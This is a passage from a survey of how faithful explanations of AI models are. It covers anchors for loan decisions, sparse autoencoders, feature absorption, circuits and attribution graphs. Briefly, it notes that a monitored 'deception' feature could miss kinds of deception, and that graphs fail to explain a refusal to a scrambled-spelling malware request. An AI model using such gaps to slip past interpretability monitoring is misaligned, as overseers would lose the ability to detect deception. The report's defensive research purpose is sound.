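Background rules can be wrong, because a combination that is missing from the records may still be possible. If a bank has never lent to anyone under 21 who owned a home, the program may learn that homeowners are at least 21 and drop age from its explanations. The first 20-year-old homeowner who applies could then receive a false explanation. A sensible compromise is to run the check with and without the background rules, and have someone who knows the subject review the anchors that fail only without the rules.

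### Testing explanations on real cases

Instead of asking a solver about every possible input, a bank can test explanations on the people who actually apply. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures for this:

- *Consistency* is the probability that another case with the same explanation has the same prediction.
- *Sufficiency* is the probability that another case that fits the explanation has the same prediction, whatever explanation it received itself.

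Suppose a model classifies a photograph as savannah because it contains a zebra. Consistency compares this photograph with the others that the program explained by a zebra. Sufficiency compares it with every photograph that contains a zebra, even if the program explained that photograph by a baobab tree. For an anchor, sufficiency is precision measured on real cases. An explanation that is sufficient in the strict sense always has a sufficiency of 1, but a sufficiency of 1 on real cases doesn't guarantee that an explanation holds for every possible input.

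The two measures can give different results. Dasgupta and colleagues produced two anchors for a 38-year-old farm worker in the Adult data, whom a boosted-tree model predicted to earn no more than $50,000. They set the precision threshold at 50% for one anchor and at 95% for the other:

| | Threshold 50% | Threshold 95% |
|---|---|---|
| People who received this anchor as their own explanation | 2,364 | 53 |
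| Of these, with the same prediction | 2,364 | 53 |
| People who fit the anchor | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of these, with the same prediction | 7,049 (95%) | 1,655 (98%) |

Consistency is perfect for both, but the anchors have exceptions among the people who fit them. Sufficiency is usually the more relevant measure, because someone who reads an explanation will probably apply it to anyone who fits it. The higher threshold added three percentage points of sufficiency, but the resulting anchor fits less than a quarter as many people. One of its three conditions is also about the weight census statisticians gave the man's record, which would mean nothing to him.

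To estimate sufficiency for a whole system, Dasgupta and colleagues sample cases and, for each one, find the other sampled cases that fit its explanation. They record the share of these that have the same prediction, then average the shares over the sample. If no other case fits an explanation, they count its share as zero.

Long explanations are hard to test this way because few people fit them. If each condition is true of half the population, independently of the others, two conditions fit one person in four and ten conditions fit about one in a thousand. In a sample of 1,000 people, an explanation that fits one person in a thousand has a 37% chance of fitting nobody else. With 5,000 people, the chance falls below 1%. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the error of their estimate depends on the sample size and on how many explanations are this rare. They also prove that a sample proportional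 to the number of different explanations is enough.

They demonstrated the problem using decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true score was 1. With 64 leaves, the estimate was accurate even for small samples. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9.

In another experiment, they explained how a model classified film reviews as positive or negative. Four methods highlighted words in the reviews, and the estimates came from samples of 1,000 reviews:

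| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency | Share of explanations that were unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 50% |
| An anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 | 44% |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 39% |
| Every word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Highlighting every word is completely faithful, and both true scores are 1. But no two reviews are identical, so the test has nothing to compare and gives zero. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that more data doesn't always help. If every case gets a different explanation, a faithful method and one with a true score of 0.5 can look the same in any sample.

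A low score may mean that explanations are false or that they are too rare to test. Reporting three figures is more informative: the share of comparisons in which the prediction was the same, the share in which it differed, and the share of explanations that fitted nobody else. A solver can help with the last group, because a long explanation fixes most of the features and leaves relatively few inputs to search for an exception.

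Results also depend on who is in the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups, one with most of the low earners and the other with most of the high earners. Of four methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in the first group and SHAP in the second. A bank that tests its explanations on homeowners should repeat the test before it uses them for students.

### What one explanation can show about a model

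Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that an auditor often cannot learn how a whole model works from explanations of single decisions. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models the reader must still consider plausible. Anchors and SHAP explanations are not informative in this sense if the model could be any decision tree, and counterfactual explanations are not informative if it could be any differentiable function (roughly, one that changes smoothly with its inputs).

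For example, an anchor might correctly describe how a model treats applicants with low incomes and high debts. It gives no information about other applicants, and a tree of unlimited size could treat them in almost any way. The auditor may therefore still face nearly as many complicated possibilities as before.

This matters less to an applicant, who wants to know about her own decision and may be satisfied with a rule that holds for people like her, than to someone who wants to infer from a few letters that a model never uses age. Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations are informative. As their title suggests, knowing that the model is simple helps. A vendor who provides only short explanations should therefore also disclose the model's size, because an anchor from a tree with eight leaves is better evidence about the tree than the same anchor from a tree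 with 8,000.

### Choosing a length and reporting the error

A bank that applies these measures should first write down which inputs it will use to measure faithfulness: every possible input, every input that obeys certain background rules, or the people who applied in a particular year. For letters to customers, the applicants of a recent year are usually the best choice. If an error on an unusual case could be serious, as in medicine, the institution also has reason to use a solver to check all inputs that could occur.

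It then computes the best explanation of each length for a large sample of decisions and plots faithfulness against length. Suppose the bank's readers can follow six conditions and it requires a precision of 95%. The results might look like this:

| Conditions | Average precision | Applicants whose explanation is below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 88% |
| 4 | 93% | 41% |
| 6 | 97% | 12% |
| 8 | 99% | 3% |

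With six conditions, 12% of applicants would get an explanation that doesn't meet the bank's own standard, even though six seem to be enough on average. The bank can give each applicant the shortest explanation that reaches 95% instead of using six conditions for everyone. For more than half of applicants, that explanation has four conditions or fewer. As with the rule summaries, the bank should check these explanations again on data from a different year.

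How precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of how proteins interact. The applicant needs a short list in which every item affects the result, because she may act on it. The scientist has more time to discard false leads but would not want the explanation to omit a real one, so a limit of six conditions would make little sense there.

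Subhash and colleagues also recommend checking whether explanations are equally good for different groups, a property they call homogeneity. Precision could average 97% overall but be 99% for older applicants and 88% for younger ones. The bank should draw a separate curve for each group it cares about. If one group needs longer explanations, a single length limit will make that group's explanations less faithful.

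The error should appear next to the explanation. A letter could list four facts and add, "Last year, 412 applicants shared these four facts with you, and we refused 401 of them." Readers can then see that applicants with these facts aren't always refused, and understand why someone they know with the same facts got a different result. The bank should also set a minimum number of cases, because readers tend to overlook whether a percentage comes from ten people or a thousand. Even when precision is high, a lender in the United States may not leave out a principal reason, so it still has to check which factors the program dropped.

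Six conditions aren't enough to explain the decision for the remaining 12% of applicants. Cutting their explanations to six anyway would hide this from them. The bank can instead tell them that the decision depended on a combination of too many facts to explain usefully in a letter, and offer the full list. It can add what would have changed the result, which is often shorter. It can also send these cases to a loan officer, who would have to give her own reasons. If the share were 40%, better letters would not be much of a solution, and the bank would have a strong reason to train a smaller model.

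## Choosing how sparse to make explanations of neural networks

A short rule list can't replace a large language model, because no short rule list can translate a contract or write a program. A list of every weight and multiplication in the model is a complete and entirely faithful explanation of it, but has billions of parts. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the product of training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Researchers who want to explain such a model have to decide how much to leave out.

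Each rule in a list of 5,000 is readable by itself, but a single neuron in a neural network usually responds to many unrelated things, so a reader may not understand even one part of the network. A suspected reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. Researchers therefore usually look for readable parts before they try to work out how the parts interact.

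### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called the layer's activity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the word "Canada", for which the activity might be a sum of patterns for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to recover such patterns, which researchers call features:

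1. It takes the activity x at one token.
2. An encoder calculates a score for each feature in a dictionary, which may have tens of thousands of features or many millions.
3. A cut-off sets all but the highest scores to zero, so only a few features remain active.
4. A decoder multiplies each active feature's pattern by its score and adds the results together. The sum is the rebuilt activity, x̂.

People then label a feature by reading passages of text on which it is active. The labels play no part in training, which minimises

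‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

The first term is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activity. As in CORELS, λ sets the penalty for each extra part. Some designs have no sparsity penalty and instead fix how many features may be active. Training usually also includes a small term that revives features that are never active.

L0 is the average number of active features per token. In this report's terms, L0 measures explanation size, and the number of features in the dictionary measures model size. A dictionary of 32,768 features with an L0 of 200 uses an average of 200 features to describe each token.

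To find out how much an autoencoder loses, researchers put the rebuilt activity back into the language model in place of the original and measure how well it still predicts text. They often report the share of performance recovered:

(loss with the activity removed − loss with the rebuilt activity) ÷ (loss with the activity removed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, removing a layer's activity raises it to 10.0, and using the rebuilt activity gives 2.4. The share recovered is (10.0 − 2.4) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0), or 95%. This figure can mislead because removing a layer's activity ruins a model, so almost anything looks good by comparison. A model with a loss of 2.4 may be much less capable than one with a loss of 2.0, so it is better to report the losses as well.

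Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a harder test at the AI company Anthropic. They trained a *transcoder*, a relative of the autoencoder that predicts what a layer will compute from its input, and used it to replace one of the two main kinds of layer throughout the model. (They left the other kind, the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as they were.) Their largest transcoders had these results:

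| Model explained | Features in the dictionary | Active per token (L0) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The replacement used 88 features per token, far more than anyone would put in a letter. Even so, with it in place, the research model's most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it, so the share on ordinary text might be higher.

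Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because they had looked at results from early trials at that level and could interpret them.

### A feature with holes in it

A sparsity penalty can make a feature look simpler than it is. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it also carried the information that the word starts with S.

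They call this *feature absorption*, and it happens because of the penalty. Every time "short" appears, the concept "starts with S" applies too, so an autoencoder with one feature for each concept has to activate both. If it adds the "starts with S" pattern to the "short" feature, it can rebuild the activity equally well with that feature alone. An L1 penalty grows with the total strength of the active features, which is 2 for two separate patterns of strength 1 but only about 1.4 (the square root of 2) for a single merged pattern. Training therefore favours the merged version.

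The researchers confirmed that the model used the "short" feature this way by switching it off, which sharply reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter of "short". Switching the feature off had no significant effect when they had already removed the "starts with S" part from it.

Absorption is hard to notice because people label a feature by looking at cases where it is active, which all fit the label, and don't see the cases where it fails to activate. Readers of a rule list have the same difficulty when the word "otherwise" hides exceptions, although they can at least see the earlier rules. Ameisen and colleagues describe the resulting kind of feature as "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". If a company monitors a single "deception" feature, absorption could leave it with a detector that misses some kinds of deception entirely.

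To find the cases a feature misses, Chanin and colleagues compared each feature with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. No autoencoder matched the probes at recognising first letters. The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by other groups, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity didn't eliminate it. A probe may therefore work better for someone who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples.

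The main proposed remedy is the *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. During training, the first part of the dictionary has to rebuild the activity by itself, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The early features must therefore work without the later, more specialised ones, which encourages them to stay general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes tests on a standard benchmark in which this design substantially reduced absorption. But Matryoshka autoencoders take more computation to train, and another training run may not find the same features.

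According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Matryoshka remedy has already been used to train Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. *Tree SAE* (2026) raises the further objection that Matryoshka and similar designs learn general and specific features without recording which specific features belong under which general ones. A reader who sees the feature "short" would still not know to look for the more general feature "starts with S". The paper's tree-structured autoencoder is designed to learn these relations too.

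### Too few active features

Absorption occurs only when one concept implies another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that a low L0 causes a more general problem whenever concepts merely tend to occur together.

Suppose concept B is present in 80% of the cases where concept A is present, each has strength 1, and only one feature may be active. A feature that represents A alone misses B in 80% of these cases, so its average squared error is 0.8. A feature that represents A plus 0.8 of B has a squared error of 0.04 when B is present and 0.64 when it isn't, which averages 0.16. The mixed feature reconstructs the activity much better, but it doesn't represent either concept alone.

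Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so the researchers tested this with artificial data whose concepts they had chosen. One test used 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts, while with an L0 of 18, some features were mixtures but many were still correct.

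They also built an autoencoder with exactly the right features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with the mixed features. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the autoencoder with the right features would look worse. A low error at a low L0 is therefore not evidence that the features are right.

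Concepts that rarely appear together can also get mixed into one feature. If texts about French poetry rarely mention Harry Potter, a feature for French poetry may include a negative amount of Harry Potter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures help explain why strengthening one feature to steer a model often works poorly, since it also changes other concepts.

For real language models, the researchers suggest checking how similar the features' patterns are to one another. When L0 is wrong, the features become mixtures that share components, so the average similarity between pairs rises. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at exactly the true L0. In two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. In a benchmark of over 100 tasks, the features were also most useful for recognising labelled concepts when L0 was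 around 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so the researchers think most are too sparse.

The similarity measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. In one of the models, it stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. A single L0 may not suit every feature, because at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. In the earlier first-letter tests on Gemma-2-2b, the cleanest features instead appeared at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. Chanin and colleagues cautioned against treating that range as an optimum, since the results also varied from letter to letter. The right L0 probably depends on which concepts a person wants to find.

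Starting training with too low an L0 is worse than starting with one that is too high. When the researchers started too high and gradually lowered L0 to the true value, the autoencoder still learned the correct features, but when they started too low and raised it, many features stayed wrong. If the right L0 is unknown, it is therefore safer to begin with more active features than seem readable, then reduce the number.

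### Features that random numbers nearly match

Research in 2026 has raised a more basic doubt, which is whether the usual tests can tell good features from bad ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built autoencoders in which either the features' patterns or the occasions on which they were active were constrained to random values. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

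| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising labelled concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A high interpretability score can't show that an autoencoder's features are good if a partly random dictionary scores nearly as high. A vendor who reports only a score of 0.90 has therefore shown very little. But the random-dictionary result doesn't prove that trained features are meaningless, because autoencoders with good features could also get these scores.

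*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose, who trained the same autoencoder repeatedly from different random starting values and found that only about 30% of the features recurred. As with unstable rule lists, a reader therefore shouldn't treat the features from one training run as the list of concepts the model uses. The paper also cites studies which found that simple classifiers recognised concepts better than autoencoder features did, and that changing the prompt steered a model better than changing a feature.

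### Cutting a network down to a circuit

A list of active features describes what a network represents at one point, but not how it gets from the input to the output. To explain that process, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network said to carry out a particular behaviour. They usually find one by deletion, as with explanations of rule models, but they remove components of the network instead of features of a case. They choose a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of the correct next word, and switch components off, often by fixing their activity at its average value (*mean ablation*). The circuit is what remains when removing anything more would weaken the behaviour too much.

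Programs often test many components together because testing them one at a time takes too long. The resulting circuit resembles an SEV explanation more than a strictly sufficient one, because it has to work for only one set of values of the other components, their averages.

Two common tests are to keep only the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives, and to remove only the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports both for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. On average, a 20-neuron circuit alone gave the expected word about the same probability as the full network did. Removing the circuit typically left only 12% of the original probability, whereas removing 11 random neurons barely changed it.

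For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing the circuit left the prediction largely intact. The network evidently had another route to the same word. Similarly, one decision of the six-rule list had two minimal sufficient explanations. A circuit shown only to reproduce a prediction may therefore be one of several, and disabling it may not stop an unwanted behaviour. The researchers used only prompts where the model gave the expected word a probability of at least 80%, so circuits for less certain predictions could be larger.

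The choice of measure also matters. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed parts of GPT-2, an older language model, as engineers do to make models cheaper to run. She examined a well-studied circuit that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. After she removed 30% of one kind of neuron, all 26 attention heads (the units that make up attention layers) in the circuit were still there, but some now pushed towards the wrong name. The model was right only 17.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Yet it was less damaged, by a general measure of text prediction, than a model with randomly removed heads. A circuit can therefore keep all its parts but do the opposite of what it is described as doing, and average performance on ordinary text may not reveal this.

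### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues combined features and circuits in *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model reached its output for one prompt. The nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt and the possible outputs. The connections show how much each node contributes to later ones.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating features for California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

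A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, which is far too many to read. To prune it, a program calculates each node's influence on the output. It scales the contributions to every node so that they add up to 1, multiplies them along each path to the output, and adds up the products. If a feature supplies half the input to a node that supplies 40% of the output, and also supplies 10% of the output directly, its influence is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. The program then keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default.

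Ameisen and colleagues show how different thresholds change the graph for one prompt that asks for an acronym. *Completeness* is roughly the share of the inputs to important nodes that the remaining features account for.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 55 removes about three-quarters of the graph and lowers completeness by 17 points. Cutting the 55 nodes to 27 lowers it by another 12. Even 27 nodes and their connections are a lot to follow, and this is a small graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to a model that generates images, the typical pruned graph had 310 nodes if it explained an image feature and 493 if it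 explained a text feature.

Researchers make the diagram fit on a page by grouping related features by hand into *supernodes*, such as "Texas", and leaving out parts they consider uninteresting. Supernodes are chunks in Miller's sense. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but boring steps. The completeness scores therefore apply only to the larger graphs, although most people read the short version.

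*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a program that uses language models to group and label features. It saves a lot of work, but the researchers tested it on only 15 graphs from one model. The program also ignores where in the prompt a feature is active and how features influence one another, so it could group two features that have similar labels but different roles.

### What the error terms stand for

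The transcoder doesn't reproduce the model perfectly, so each graph also contains *error nodes*, which represent the difference between what the transcoder predicted and what the model computed. An error node affects later nodes, but it has no inputs and nobody can interpret it. Including error nodes is more honest than leaving them out, because readers can see how much of the output comes from unexplained sources.

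Sometimes error nodes dominate the graph. In one example, someone used scrambled spelling and capitalization to ask a model for malicious software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. The method may therefore fail on the prompts that most interest an auditor studying how a model handles unusual attacks.

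The researchers calculated the error nodes to make the graph's output match the model's exactly, so that match is not evidence of faithfulness. Changing a feature in the model and checking the predicted effects gives better evidence. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were reasonably good one layer later but became much worse over many layers.

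Error nodes don't cover everything missing from the graphs. The graphs take the attention patterns, which determine where the model moves information from, as given. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose B because of a feature marking B as the answer's label, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct.

Shortening a graph can also change its explanation of the model. For one prompt about capitals, an older type of transcoder produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The newer type merged them into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another, and the shorter one did not. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is less faithful.

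Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that this share is hard to measure precisely, and that even their published examples, which are successes, capture only a small part of what the model does. They were judging their own method, using software they knew well, so an outside auditor should probably expect a lower share at first.

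### Training the network to be sparse

An alternative is to train a network with few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models for Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

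They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activity. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit from the sparse model, performance on its task fell severely, so the circuits passed both tests.

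The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. This explanation is about as long as some of the rules people read in the experiments described earlier.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. But if the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. Dense models of similar ability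 made the same mistake. Predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a good score on the original task, because the circuit wasn't selected for it.

Gao and colleagues say that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers haven't managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

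The researchers also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that people could study the sparse model in its place. Changing the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark had the expected effect on the dense model. A second test had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

Follow-up work in 2026 has had mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined a less computationally demanding option, removing weights from a trained image classifier. This made the weights more modular but did not shrink the circuits, which at equal fidelity contained between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points more of the network's nodes than the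 dense model's circuits did.

This result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who imposed sparsity throughout training, when training could still reorganise the network. The two studies also used different kinds of network and counted different parts. The result does mean that a vendor can't make a model easier to explain just by deleting most of its weights, and that "90% sparse" in a product description refers to the size of the model rather than the size of its explanation.

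### Whether people understand smaller circuits better

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability". They checked three circuits by interpreting them themselves, which took a researcher about a day per circuit, and they had picked tasks that looked simple. No one seems to have published an experiment comparing how well people understand larger and smaller circuits for the same behaviour, although a small study could have been missed.

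The closest evidence comes from *Graphionale* (2026), in which people made decisions using graphs of a language model's written reasons rather than circuits. On verbal problems, they complained about complicated branching, and the feature they rated highest let them open branches only when they wanted to. *Graphionale* recommends pruning the graphs to the nodes that matter for the decision. But these graphs use ordinary sentences, whereas a reader of a circuit also has to trust the label on every node.

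Those labels can mislead even specialists. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they could check exactly when each feature was active, and found they had mislabelled many of them. For example, they had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as refusals. A circuit with ten wrongly labelled nodes could easily be worse for a reader than one with thirty correctly labelled nodes.

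Researchers could use the bracket circuit to run the missing experiment. They could give one group the small circuit, another group a larger circuit from a dense model, and a third group only examples of the model's answers. All three groups would then predict whether the model will correctly close a list longer than any in the examples. As in the apartment experiment, comparing the first two groups with the third would show whether people predict less accurately with an explanation than without one.
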